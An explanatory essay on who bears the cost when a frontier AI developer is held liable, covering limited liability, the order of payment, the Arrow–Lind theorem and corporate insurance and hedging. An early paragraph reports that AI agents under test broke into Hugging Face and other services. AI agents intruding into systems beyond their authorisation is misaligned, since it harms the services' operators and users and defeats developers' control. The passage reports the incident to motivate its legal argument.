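# Shareholder diversification, limited liability and how much loss AI developers can absorb

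## Who pays when an AI developer is held liable

Liability for AI harm is the legal duty of a company or person to compensate people whom an AI system has injured. In the United States this duty comes mostly from tort law, a largely judge-made body of rules under which people can sue those who wrongfully harm them, even without a contract. Damages are the money a court orders the losing defendant to pay. Much of the current argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

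In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into several other services. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, used the incident to argue that when a model goes awry, the companies hosting and using it might have to pay no matter how careful they had been. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, describes growing support for that kind of rule and passes on a report that AI executives privately expect a major incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or power. A long failure of the power grid could cost far more than the $1.5 billion Anthropic has already paid authors and book publishers, which VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI's existential legal crisis*, call the biggest copyright settlement in history.

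When a court orders a frontier AI developer to pay for a very large harm, the loss falls on people such as the company's shareholders, its lenders and perhaps its customers. If the company runs out of money, the victims bear the rest of the loss.

Whether a developer owes damages depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the ordinary rule, it owes them only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it owes them even if it took all due care, as someone who stores explosives in a populated area does. Courts have not settled how these rules apply to general-purpose AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Under either rule, a company's financial resources limit how much victims can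 collect (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*).

### Shares, debt and limited liability

Companies raise money mainly through debt, which they promise to repay to lenders with interest, and equity, which entitles shareholders to whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. A company's market value is its share price times the number of shares, so it measures what investors think that remainder is worth.

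Shareholders are entitled only to what is left after a company meets its other obligations, so they bear the loss from an ordinary award of damages. If a healthy company pays $1bn to victims, it still owes its lenders the same amount as before, and its shareholders are $1bn poorer, taxes aside.

This works only while the company has something left after paying its debts. Once it cannot pay them, it is insolvent, and limited liability starts to matter. Under this rule, shareholders can lose what they invested but owe nothing more for the company's debts. Someone who put $2,000 into the shares can lose only that $2,000. A self-employed builder who injures a passer-by has no such protection and may have to pay damages from personal savings. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages that a court might award. The unpaid part of the loss is whatever the company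 still owes once its insurance and assets are exhausted.

When a company is insolvent, some creditors are paid before others. A secured lender has a legal right to be paid first from particular assets, as a mortgage lender does from a house. Tort victims are usually unsecured creditors, who have no claim on any particular asset. But unlike a bank or supplier, which chose to deal with the company and could ask for better terms, the victims never agreed to lend it anything.

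### The best risk bearer

One long-standing reason to make developers bear large losses, apart from punishment, is based on the fact that the same loss hurts some people more than others.

The economist Steven Shavell gives the example of a man with $30,000 who faces a 5 percent chance of losing $20,000, in a chapter of his *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987) reproduced on Harvard's *Risk* page. The man's expected loss, the amount multiplied by its probability, is $1,000. A risk-neutral person cares only about the expected loss and would pay at most $1,000 to avoid the gamble. Shavell's man is risk-averse. Each extra dollar matters less to him than the one before, so losing $20,000 hurts him more than twice as much as losing $10,000. Given the satisfaction Shavell assigns him at each level of wealth, he would pay about $2,770 to avoid the gamble. The excess over his expected loss,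 about $1,770, is the risk premium.

If he splits the loss equally with a second person in the same position, each faces a 5 percent chance of losing $10,000. On the same figures, each would pay about $820 to avoid that risk, of which $500 is expected loss and the rest is a risk premium. The two premiums total roughly $650, compared with $1,770 when one man carried the whole loss. If a hundred such people split the loss, their premiums total less than $10, although the expected loss is still $1,000.

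A large company's losses are spread across many shareholders, so each typically bears only a small part. The Arrow–Lind theorem, a result from the economics of public investment, states the conditions under which the total risk premium shrinks to zero as more people share a project. Many shareholders are also diversified, meaning that any one company is a small part of their wealth, typically because they hold a fund with shares in hundreds of firms. Bad luck at one firm tends to cancel against good luck at another, so Shavell argues that such shareholders will often want each firm to act in a roughly risk-neutral way. Diversification does not remove systematic risk, which moves with the whole economy and hits most firms together.

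Under the best-risk-bearer argument, society should put a loss on whoever can spread it most cheaply. A developer with many diversified owners can spread far more of a loss than an injured person, who has only one body and one home. On this view, the developer should therefore pay, even for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

Judges made a version of this argument long before AI. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), a waitress sued the bottler after a bottle broke in her hand and cut it deeply. A majority of the California Supreme Court upheld her award because the jury could infer negligence. Justice Traynor agreed with the result but argued that manufacturers should be liable for injuries from defective products even when they weren't negligent. He wrote that an injury may be "an overwhelming misfortune to the person injured", while the manufacturer can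 insure against it and spread the cost among the public.

Traynor was thinking more about insurance premiums and prices than about shareholders. A bottler that expects a few bottles to explode each year can add a fraction of a cent to the price of every bottle. An AI developer that has just caused one enormous accident has a harder time recovering the money from customers, since they can switch to a rival that has no such debt. A very large loss that the developer didn't foresee and build into its prices therefore falls mainly on its owners, and the case for making them bear it depends heavily on who they are.

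### Bearing a loss and preventing it

Traynor also argued that responsibility should lie where it would "most effectively reduce the hazards" of defective products. Who would be led by liability to make accidents less likely is a separate question from who can bear the losses most cheaply, and an argument that succeeds on one question may fail on the other.

Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, complained in 1961 that people used the term "risk distribution" for several different ideas. In *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, Geistfeld (2014) identifies these as liability's effect on how society uses its resources, the spreading of losses, and the fairness of the final distribution. He explains that the standard economic treatment addresses the first two in order. Liability should first induce people who create risks to take every precaution worth its cost, and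 the law should then spread the remaining risk as cheaply as possible.

The party best able to absorb a loss may not be the one best able to prevent it. A national treasury can spread a loss over every taxpayer in the country, more widely than any company can. But taxpayers do not decide how a developer tests its models, and a developer that counts on the treasury to pay has less reason to test them well. The engineer who runs the tests may be able to prevent an accident but could pay for almost none of the damage.

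Developer liability is appealing partly because a rich company controls the precautions and its owners seem able to absorb the loss. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, presents strict liability for AI as a way to shift risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes from it. It can do this only up to the amount the companies can pay. The public bears any loss beyond that, whatever a court orders, and the owners have no further financial reason to prevent it. Viscusi and Hersch, in *Assessing the Insurance Role of Tort Liability After Calabresi*, still see value in tort law as a way of spreading risk, but they list catastrophic and correlated losses among the things that strain it, and these are the losses people most fear from AI. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects that full compensation in some scenarios of mass harm would bankrupt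 even the richest developers.

### The order of payment

A loss uses up one source of money after another, roughly in the following order.

1. **Liability insurance.** The insurer pays up to the limit of the policy, and the burden passes to its own shareholders and to other customers through their premiums. LawAI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), written for a California working group on frontier AI, count this added ability to compensate victims among the main benefits of insurance. Insurers typically insist on a cap, however, and in 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues could not tell from public records how much cover frontier developers had, if any.
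2. **Cash and earnings.** The company draws on its bank balance and current profits. This is shareholders' money, though the company may have meant it for new data centers.
3. **New capital.** The company sells new shares or borrows more. Investors will provide the money only if they expect the business to be worth more than its debts after it has paid the victims.
4. **The rest of the shareholders' stake.** If nobody will put in new money, the company goes into bankruptcy. A court can then order the sale of the business or give it to the creditors, and the old shares become worthless.
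5. **Lenders and other creditors.** Secured lenders take the value of the assets pledged to them. Unsecured creditors share what is left, so a huge damages claim reduces what suppliers and bondholders get back. Bankruptcy law fixes the exact ranking.
6. **Victims and the state.** Victims bear whatever remains unpaid, unless the government steps in with disaster relief, medical care or a bailout.

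### Three losses at an example company

A hypothetical developer has a market value of $1,000bn and holds $80bn in cash. Its chips and buildings, worth $60bn, secure $50bn of loans. It has contracted to buy $300bn of computing over the coming years. Its liability insurance pays up to $1bn.

The cash and the unpledged value of the chips and buildings ($60bn minus $50bn) come to $90bn. The other $910bn of market value is the price investors put on future profits, not money that anyone can withdraw. That price depends on the staff, models and customers, and on the belief that the purchased computing will earn more than it costs.

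Insurance pays first, and it covers all of a $0.5bn loss if the policy includes this kind of claim. The developer is then affected mainly when it renews the policy.

If the loss is $20bn, the insurer pays $1bn and the company pays $19bn from cash, which leaves it with $61bn. Its market value should fall by about 1.9 percent. A household with $200,000 in savings, 1 percent of it in this company, would lose $38 on its $2,000 holding. The best-risk-bearer argument looks very strong in this case, because victims receive everything they are owed and the typical diversified owner would barely notice the loss.

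The company could absorb considerably larger losses by raising new capital. If the loss were $150bn, insurance and cash would cover $81bn, and the company would have to raise the other $69bn. Investors would accept roughly 7.5 percent of the shares for that money, because the business would still be worth about $920bn. The loss would be painful but survivable for the existing owners, whose shares would still be worth $851bn.

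If the claim is $2,000bn, nobody will buy new shares, because the claim is twice the value of the whole company and any new money would go straight to the victims. How much the victims collect then depends on what happens to the $910bn. In the best case, a court gives them the entire business and it keeps its former value, with the computing contracts still running. In a much worse case, customers and staff leave and the expected profits disappear.

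| Money reaching victims | $0.5bn loss | $20bn loss | $2,000bn loss, business keeps its value | $2,000bn loss, future profits vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $0.5bn | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Cash | none | $19bn | $80bn | $80bn |
| Rest of the company | none | none | $920bn | $10bn |
| **Unpaid part of the loss** | none | none | $999bn | $1,909bn |

Even the last column overstates how much the company could pay victims. If the contracts collapsed and the computing suppliers claimed their full $300bn, ranking equally with the victims, the victims' share of the remaining $90bn would drop to about $78bn.

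The shareholders lose $1,000bn in both versions of the largest loss, but nearly all of it reaches the victims in one version, while most of it reaches nobody in the other. The household with $200,000 in savings loses its $2,000 holding, or 1 percent of its savings, and owes nothing more. Suppose the accident did $200,000 of damage to each of ten million other households. Each would get back about $100,000 in the best case and about $9,000 if the future profits vanished, and would have to cover the rest itself or ask the government for it.

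## The Arrow–Lind argument that widely owned firms are neutral towards risk

When the example developer paid out $20bn, a household with 1 percent of its savings in the shares lost $38. A household can judge a possible loss that small almost entirely by its average cost. The best-known theoretical support for extending this attitude to a whole company is a paper about governments, *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind.

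Private investors normally want a higher expected return from a riskier project, such as a dam whose benefits depend on rainfall. Arrow and Lind argued that a government can ignore the risk and look only at the expected return if a very large number of taxpayers share the gains and losses. Spreading a project over more taxpayers makes each person's risk smaller but also exposes more people to risk. Arrow and Lind proved that the first effect outweighs the second.

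A government is also diversified because it runs thousands of projects, which economists call pooling. Arrow and Lind's argument does not rely on pooling, so it would work even for a government with a single dam. In a passage quoted by Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, they wrote that their result holds "not because the government is able to pool investments" but because the government distributes each risk among many people.

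### The proof

Suppose that n people share a loss equally. The loss has an expected size of μ and a variance of σ², which is the average squared difference between the actual loss and the expected one.

1. A person who faces a small risk would pay a premium of about ½ × A × (variance of the risk) to be rid of it. This approximation comes from the economist John Pratt. A is the person's absolute risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as the person gets richer.
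2. Each person bears 1/n of the loss. Dividing a loss by n divides its variance by n², so each person's premium is about ½Aσ²/n².
3. There are n people, so their premiums add up to about ½Aσ²/n.

As n grows, this total shrinks towards zero, while the expected loss across the whole group stays at μ. Doubling the number of people halves each person's share, which cuts each premium to a quarter, so the total premium halves.

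These three steps treat everyone's other income as fixed. Magill (1984), in *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, gives a more general proof in which other income varies too. Write y for a bearer's other income, L for the whole loss and u′(y) for the value to that person of one more dollar. If the bearer's share is very small, paying it reduces their expected satisfaction by about E[u′(y)L]/n, where E means the expected value. Dividing by E[u′(y)] turns satisfaction back into money. After subtracting the expected loss and adding up over n similar people, the total premium approaches

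cov(u′(y), L) / E[u′(y)].

The covariance in the numerator is positive if the loss tends to arrive when people are poor and a dollar matters more to them than usual. If the loss is unrelated to their other income, the covariance and the premium are both zero. Magill also shows that the people sharing the loss can have different incomes and attitudes to risk, as long as those differences stay within bounds as more people join.

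### A 1 percent chance of losing $20bn

Suppose a company's owners together face a 1 percent chance of losing $20bn, an expected loss of $200m. Each owner has $1m of wealth and a relative risk aversion of 2. Relative risk aversion is absolute risk aversion, A, multiplied by wealth, so A is 2 divided by one million. The variance of the loss is 0.01 × 0.99 × ($20bn)², or about 4 × 10¹⁸ squared dollars.

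With one million owners, the total premium under the formula is about $4m, or 2 percent of the expected loss. With 100,000 owners, it is about $40m. The formula is only an approximation for small risks, so the last column below gives the exact premium for owners with this degree of risk aversion.

| Number of owners | Each owner's part of the $20bn | Total premium by the formula | Exact total premium |
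|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $2,000 | $0.4m | $0.4m |
| 1 million | $20,000 | $4m | $4m |
| 100,000 | $200,000 | $40m | $49m |
| 25,000 | $800,000 | $158m | $762m |

The formula is very accurate when each owner stands to lose 2 percent of their wealth or less. Its result is a fifth too low when they stand to lose 20 percent, and it is useless at 80 percent. At that level, the owners would pay nearly five times the expected loss to be rid of the risk, so they are clearly not neutral towards it.

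A relative risk aversion of 2 is fairly low. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, collects estimates from investment returns and surveys, and many of these estimates lie between about 5 and 9. With a value of 7 and one million owners, the formula gives a total premium of about $14m. That is still small compared with $200m, so the conclusion for widely shared losses doesn't depend much on how risk-averse people are.

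### The conditions

The theorem requires many people to share the risk, and each person's share must also be small compared with the rest of their wealth. Magill gives an example in which the risk premium never disappears, however many people share the project. The project is everyone's only source of income, and they care about proportional changes in that income. If someone's share falls to a millionth of the project, their income shrinks by the same factor, so the gamble is as large relative to their income as before.

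The loss must also be something that people can divide. Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), point out that the theorem fails for public goods, such as clean air, because one person's benefit does not shrink when others enjoy it too. The same is true of public harms. Shareholders can split the bill for a blackout, but each person who loses electricity bears the whole outage, however many others lose it too. The theorem therefore applies to the compensation for an accident but not to the harm itself.

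Later economists have attacked the independence condition more than any other. *Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, by Christian Gollier, quotes Arrow and Lind's own warning that their results require returns to be "independent of other components of national income". An AI accident that damaged the whole economy would break this condition, because the bill would come due just as the owners' other investments were falling.

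Finally, the bearers have to pay their shares. In Magill's version the shares add up to one, so the group pays for every dollar of the loss. This is a natural assumption about taxpayers, because a government can raise taxes to cover the full cost of a failed dam.

### From taxpayers to shareholders

Shareholders divide a company's gains and losses much as taxpayers divide a government's. Arrow and Lind saw the parallel and accepted that the cost of risk would be negligible to a corporation's owners if each held only a small stake. But they doubted that private corporations were generally neutral towards risk in practice. Some shareholders hold blocks of stock that make up a large part of their wealth. Managers' careers and incomes also depend on how the firm does, so managers with some freedom may turn down risks that shareholders would like them to take.

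Smith works out what the shareholders would want, measuring their attitudes to risk by risk tolerance, which is 1 divided by A. A person with a risk tolerance of $100,000 is roughly indifferent between doing nothing and taking an even chance of winning $100,000 or losing $50,000. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of a company wants it to act with a risk tolerance equal to the shareholder's own divided by s. In Smith's example, a person with a risk tolerance of $100,000 has $10,000 invested in a company worth $10bn. This shareholder owns a millionth of the company and would like it to have a risk tolerance of $100bn, ten times its value.

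Shareholders differ, and the company can have only one policy. Smith requires that if some shareholders prefer one gamble to another and none of them prefers the reverse, the company should prefer it too. He proves from this that the company's risk tolerance must lie somewhere between the lowest and the highest of the figures its shareholders would choose. For an investor who has a fraction f of their wealth in a company worth V, the preferred figure is

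p × V / f,

where p is the investor's risk tolerance as a proportion of their wealth. The investor's actual wealth drops out of the formula, and so does the number of other shareholders. What matters is how much of their wealth they have put into this one company.

In the table, one million people with $1m each have $1,000bn between them, so they could own all of the example developer only by putting everything they had into it. Even then, the premium on a 1 percent chance of losing $20bn would be $4m, because $20bn is 2 percent of the company's value. If the owners had 1 percent of their wealth in the company, as in the household example, the premium would fall to about $40,000. Whether the people bearing a loss are described as numerous or as diversified, the premium is therefore small for the same reason, which is that they have a great deal of other wealth for each dollar at risk.

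Smith concludes that a company whose shareholders have no more than 5 percent of their wealth in it should have a risk tolerance at least equal to its value. The rules of thumb he found among decision analysts, who advise companies on risky choices, were much more cautious. One, based on interviews with top executives, set risk tolerance at about a sixth of the book value of shareholders' equity. Smith notes that a manager with everything invested in the firm might well choose a similar figure.

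He sides with the shareholders for a legal reason. He cites Easterbrook and Fischel, two scholars of corporate law, for the view that lenders and employees have contracts to protect them, while shareholders rely on the managers' duty of loyalty. Managers who owe this duty should set their own fears aside. This argument is about how companies ought to treat their shareholders, so it is weak evidence of how they actually behave.

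A company's share price reflects what investors would pay for one more share, not the benefit of all the shares they already hold. In Smith's simple market model, the share-price discount for a small risk is about twice what the owners would pay to avoid that risk. A company that tried to maximise its share price would therefore take slightly less risk than its shareholders would want. With one million owners in the example, though, the discount would be about $8m instead of $4m, which is hardly enough to change a decision.

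Smith also assumes that managers and shareholders agree on the probabilities. That is a much bigger assumption for AI accidents than for drilling an oil well. If the managers think the chance of the $20bn loss is one in 10,000 rather than one in 100, the expected loss falls from $200m to $2m. Such a disagreement would matter far more than any plausible risk premium. Owners who are neutral towards risk can still have the wrong probability.

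Bednarek and Moszoro (2014), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem Revisited*, used company ownership records to look for the effect. Companies with more dispersed ownership had higher valuations, and their managers held less cash and invested more in fixed assets such as buildings and machinery, as one would expect if dispersed owners ask for a smaller risk premium and managers act on their preferences. The results held up with controls for how easily the shares trade and for several measures of governance. But these are correlations, and successful companies may simply attract more shareholders. Bednarek and Moszoro also acknowledge that earlier studies of institutional ownership pointed the other way.

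Shavell's remark about diversified shareholders similarly lets economists of accident law judge whether a company will take a precaution by comparing its cost with the reduction in expected damages, without asking who the shareholders are or how they feel about risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) applies this approach to frontier AI. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, sets aside the usual reason for buying insurance, a dislike of risk, because he regards firms as typically risk-neutral. He argues that many large firms still buy insurance because of the services that come with a policy, such as help with preventing losses and handling claims.

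Trout wants compulsory insurance so that insurers will push developers towards better precautions. His case thus has little to do with protecting shareholders from risk. The first problem he lists is that some firms are judgment-proof, which can be a serious problem even if Arrow and Lind's argument is correct.

### Whether the state bears risk more cheaply than the stock market

If spreading a risk makes it nearly costless, a government might seem a better owner of risky projects than any company, because it can spread the risk over everyone in the country. Foldes and Rees noted that the theorem, if it applied generally, would support both more public investment and state participation in private ventures. Economists argued about this for years, and their disagreement matters for AI liability because the state is the obvious alternative to shareholders for bearing large losses.

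Jack Hirshleifer had already taken the opposite view in the 1960s. He argued that a government should require the same return from a project as investors require from a similarly risky private industry. If people can trade risks freely in markets, the market price of a risk reflects how much they mind bearing it, and they mind it no less when they bear it through their taxes. On this view, a government that ignores risk will divert money from private projects to public ones that are worth less.

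Agnar Sandmo made a related point in *Discount Rates for Public Investment Under Uncertainty* (1972), which is that public investments often resemble private ones. A state-owned steelworks does well in the same years as private steelworks, so its profits are correlated with what people earn elsewhere. It adds to a risk that taxpayers already bear as investors and workers, so the government should require the same return that stock market investors require for that kind of risk.

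This reply is consistent with Arrow and Lind's mathematics, but it removes most of the state's supposed advantage. Diversified shareholders, like taxpayers, can bear a risk at almost no cost if it is independent of the rest of the economy, but a risk that moves with the economy is costly for both groups. The state has a clear advantage mainly where private owners are few or have too much of their wealth in one investment.

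Foldes and Rees found a further difficulty in the way governments collect money. Arrow and Lind had assumed that the state gives each taxpayer a fixed share of a project's gains or losses. If the state instead pays for a failed project by raising the rate of income tax, someone who has a good year pays more than someone who has a bad year. Each person's payment then depends on their income, even if the total bill does not. Foldes and Rees showed that, apart from some special cases they thought unrealistic, the theorem holds only if the project's income is untaxed and the government keeps none of it for other spending. They concluded that the theorem applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances.

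Their conclusion is harsher than their argument warrants in one respect. As they say in a footnote, the tax system may make a project's effects offset people's other gains and losses, and cautious taxpayers value such a risk at more than its average return. For example, the extra income tax for a failed project falls most heavily on people who are having a good year. This objection hardly applies to companies, because a shareholder's part of a loss depends on how many shares they hold, not on what they earned that year.

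Joram Mayshar, also writing in 1977, thought that the tax system let the state spread private risks without owning anything. Christiansen (1990), in *Subsidization of Risky Investment Under Income Taxation and Moral Hazard*, sets out the idea in a simplified model. Each person makes a risky investment whose return depends on luck, but the average return across the population is certain. An income tax takes a fraction of everyone's returns, and the government hands the revenue back in equal payments, so the lucky support the unlucky. But a person who invests more shares the extra tax revenue with everybody else, and so has too little reason to invest. Mayshar concluded that the government should encourage risky private investment, which in this model means offering an interest rate below the world market rate.

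Christiansen objects that the model doesn't explain why people can't buy private insurance. It also implies that the best tax rate is 100 percent, which would give everyone perfect insurance and leave the subsidy with no purpose. He therefore adds moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. The best tax rate then drops below 100 percent, because investors make an effort only if they keep some of their own gains and losses. The subsidy is still justified under assumptions he finds reasonable, since people with more invested try harder to make the investment succeed.

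A government that agreed to cover AI losses would face the same moral hazard. None of these writers showed that taxpayers bear an independent risk much more cheaply than well-diversified shareholders do, so shifting a loss to taxpayers gains little when Arrow and Lind's conditions hold.

### The part of a loss that shareholders do not pay

Because of limited liability, the comparison between taxpayers and shareholders does not hold for losses larger than the company can pay. Smith's calculations cover only the money that shareholders receive or give up after the company has settled with its lenders, employees and everyone else, so they leave out any loss that the company cannot pay.

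Suppose the example developer, worth $1,000bn, has a 1 percent chance of causing $2,000bn of harm. The expected harm is $20bn, but the shareholders can lose at most $1,000bn, so their expected loss is $10bn. If they have 1 percent of their wealth in the company and a relative risk aversion of 2, their risk premium adds about $0.1bn. They are nearly neutral towards the risk, as the theorem predicts, but they can lose only half of what the accident would cost.

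The victims bear the other $1,000bn of damage even if they receive the whole business at full value. Suppose they are ten million households, each with $400,000 of wealth before the accident and the same attitude to risk as the shareholders. Each faces a 1 percent chance of bearing about $100,000 of unpaid damage, a quarter of its wealth. The households' combined expected loss is also $10bn, but their risk premium is about $3.3bn, roughly 33 times that of the shareholders.

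## Why firms with diversified owners still avoid large losses

Diversified owners would pay only about $40,000 above the expected cost to be rid of the example developer's 1 percent chance of losing $20bn. No insurer could sell cover that cheaply, because premiums also have to pay for the insurer's staff, capital and profit. A company run for such owners should therefore buy very little insurance and have little interest in hedging, which means buying financial contracts that pay out when, for example, an exchange rate moves against the company.

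Until the 1970s most finance specialists accepted this conclusion, according to *A Framework for Risk Management* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1994). An investor who owns shares in a company that loses when oil gets cheaper can also buy shares in one that gains, so neither company needs to hedge for the investor.

Yet large companies do insure and hedge. *On the Determinants of Corporate Hedging* (Nance, Smith and Smithson, 1993) reports that 104 of 169 surveyed firms had used hedging contracts in 1986. *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2013) reports that 59 percent of 1,808 large American companies bought terrorism insurance, which is about as close as a company comes to insuring against a rare disaster.

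Most explanations keep the assumption that owners are neutral towards risk and start from the observation that a large loss can cost them more than the damages.

### Costs on top of the damages

Beatty, Gron and Jorgensen (2005), in *Corporate risk management*, write a company's expected value as

Π − pE[L] − pqC.

Π is the firm's profit if nothing goes wrong, p is the chance of an accident, and E[L] is the average loss when one happens. An accident also has probability q of causing financial distress, in which the company can't pay its debts or seems unlikely to. Distress costs a further C, which lowers average profit, so even owners who care only about averages will pay to avoid it.

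Part of C is direct, such as fees for lawyers and accountants in a bankruptcy. These fees grow more slowly than the company, so they matter little to a very large firm. The indirect costs can be much bigger. Suppliers stop giving credit, customers worry that the product won't exist next year, and managers cancel good projects to save cash.

A company may have to cancel projects long before it is near bankruptcy. *Risk Management* (1993), by Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, bases its theory of hedging on the fact that outside money costs a company more than money it has earned. Investors can't see exactly what a company is worth, so they suspect that it sells new shares when the price is too high. The paper cites figures showing that share prices fall by about 3 percent when companies issue shares. Lenders also hesitate to lend to a heavily indebted company, because it may use a new loan to pay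 off old ones.

In their example, an invented drug company called Omega wants to spend $200m on research and will not raise outside money. Spending $200m would create $90m of value after costs, while spending $100m would create only $60m. Omega's cash flow is equally likely to be $100m, $200m or $300m, depending on the dollar's exchange rate. If the dollar rises, Omega has only $100m, so it has to halve its research and loses $30m of value. A hedge that fixes cash flow at $200m makes no money on average, but it is worth $10m to the owners because it prevents that $30m loss, which would otherwise happen one time in three.

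The same reasoning applies to the example developer's $20bn loss, ignoring its small insurance policy. Froot and colleagues cite a study in which companies cut capital spending by about 35 cents for each dollar of cash flow they lost. At that rate, the developer would cut $7bn of investment. If each dollar cut would have earned 30 cents more than it cost, as in Omega's case, the owners lose another $2.1bn. A 1 percent chance of losing $2.1bn is worth $21m, roughly 500 times the $40,000 risk premium. Disrupted investment is therefore a far better reason for diversified owners to be cautious than dislike of risk, although it adds only about a tenth to the expected loss.

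A frontier developer may well suffer more than this. Froot and colleagues point out that a factory can serve as security for a loan, while a trained workforce or market share can't. A developer can borrow against its chips, but it has to pay for research staff and unfinished models with cash or new shares. If it already needs new capital every year, an accident forces it to raise more just when investors are least sure what the company is worth.

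How much this matters depends on how the accident affects the rest of the industry. Froot and colleagues contrast Omega with an oil company, which has less cash when oil is cheap but also fewer wells worth drilling, so it needs less of a hedge. Similarly, if an AI disaster led governments to halt the training of larger models everywhere, the developer would have less cash but also fewer investments worth making. If the disaster damaged only one developer while demand for AI kept growing, that developer could not afford valuable investments that its rivals could still make.

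### Taxes

Smith and Stulz (1985), in *The Determinants of Firms' Hedging Policies*, added that tax gives companies a reason to avoid large losses, because steadier profits can lower their average tax bill. Suppose the tax rate is 20 percent and the government gives nothing back in a bad year. A company with a steady profit of $10bn pays $2bn. A company that is equally likely to make $30bn or lose $10bn has the same average profit but pays $3bn on average, because it owes $6bn in good years and nothing in bad ones.

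Real tax codes soften this effect by letting companies set losses against profits from other years. Using simulations, *Tax incentives to hedge* (Graham and Smith, 1999) found that taxes on average reward companies for steadier income, but in about a quarter of cases they reward more variable income. The evidence that companies respond to these incentives is mixed. Nance and colleagues found that companies that hedged faced more steeply rising taxes, while a test described in the review *Elements Of Corporate Hedging Policy* found no relationship. Beatty and colleagues doubt that the tax argument matters much for rare, very large liabilities, since a company that will probably never have such an accident has much the same taxable income with or without insurance.

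### People who cannot diversify

An employee usually has one job, so they can't spread their risk like a shareholder who owns small stakes in several hundred companies. David Mayers and Clifford Smith argued in a 1982 paper, summarised in Seigfreid's *On the Corporate Demand for Insurance*, that companies buy insurance partly to protect people who can't bear risk as easily as shareholders can. Employees who fear that the company will fail want higher pay, and suppliers with the same fear want cash in advance. If insurance costs less than these concessions, the owners gain by buying it.

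Frontier developers depend heavily on a few researchers, and Trout notes that those in California can leave for a competitor because the state does not enforce non-compete clauses. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the board resigned. A researcher with an offer from a rival doesn't need much extra pay to accept the risk that the company will fail. The owners are exposed instead, because a departing team can take much of the company's value with it.

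This complicates the best-risk-bearer argument, in which the risk premium is the only cost of putting a loss on a developer. Abandoned research is a loss to society as well as to the owners. But if a team and its customers move to a rival, others gain much of what the owners lose.

Managers can't diversify either, and they decide what to insure. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues cite work suggesting that risk managers over-insure so that nobody can blame them for an uncovered loss. In *A View Inside Corporate Risk Management*, Bodnar, Giambona and colleagues (2019) asked managers why their firms manage risk, and the answers suggested that the managers' own risk aversion was part of the reason. In *The Theory and Practice of Corporate Risk Management*, a survey of more than 1,100 risk managers by Giambona, Graham and colleagues, almost 90 percent of those outside finance said they hedged to increase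 expected cash flow, and 70 to 80 percent said they did so to smooth earnings or satisfy shareholders' expectations. Few managers are likely to tell a survey that they are protecting their own jobs, so the cash-flow answer probably makes their motives look better than they are.

### BP and the use of insurers for small claims

Many large companies buy insurance mainly for the insurer's services, as Trout pointed out. In the early 1990s, BP took this reasoning further than most large oil companies, which paid small losses themselves and insured the big ones. *Corporate Insurance Strategy* (Doherty and Smith, 2020), a reprint of an article from that time, explains that BP bought insurance mainly for smaller losses, where insurers were good at assessing risks and processing claims. It carried the large losses itself because its investors were diversified. Insurers also had limited capacity for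 losses of that size and would have recovered any payment through higher premiums in later years.

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill tested this policy in 2010. BP's captive, an insurance company that BP itself owned, covered losses only up to $700m, and the parent company bore the rest. BP's shares had lost almost half their value by June, according to Insurance Times. BP survived, so the spill doesn't show that the policy was wrong. But Coppack reports that BP had a huge balance sheet and many uncorrelated risks. BP also relied on oil fields, which can't leave for a competitor as employees can. A developer with one main line of business and a mobile workforce should be slower to copy the policy.

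### What companies did when liability insurance became expensive

The most relevant test of these theories comes from the American liability insurance crisis of 1985–86. Premiums for product liability insurance, which pays when a company's products injure people, rose several-fold within months, and insurers reduced the amounts they would cover. Beatty and colleagues studied 115 companies that had been insured before the crisis. Sixty dropped their insurance and 55 kept it. The study's estimates of how each company characteristic changed the probability of staying insured are below.

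| Characteristic before the crisis | Change in probability of keeping insurance |
|---|---|
| Larger company* | 12 to 16 points lower |
| No debt at all | 29 to 38 points lower |
| More debt, among companies that had some* | 15 to 21 points lower |
| Unused tax losses from earlier years | 22 to 34 points higher |
| Share price moves more closely with the market* | 12 to 17 points higher |
| More stock options* | about 13 points lower |

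*For an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies in the sample.*

Most of this fits the theory that companies avoid large losses because financial distress and outside finance are costly. Large companies and those without debt could absorb a claim more easily. A company whose shares follow the market tends to run short of cash when new capital is expensive for everyone. However, the estimate for debt-free companies shrank and lost statistical significance once the economists controlled for managers' pay. Companies with more growth opportunities were also not clearly more likely to stay insured, although they should have had more to lose.

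A profitable company may recover part of a damages payment through an immediate tax refund, if the law allows one. An AI developer that has lost money for years may have no past profits to set the payment against, in which case it has to find the full amount at once.

Companies that dropped insurance also seem to have become safer in other ways. Their share prices were about as volatile in 1984 as those of companies that kept it, but five years later their typical daily movement was 2.7 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for the insured companies. Beatty and colleagues suggest that the uninsured companies made up for the extra liability risk by cutting risk elsewhere. The sample is small, and these were manufacturers far smaller than today's frontier developers, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

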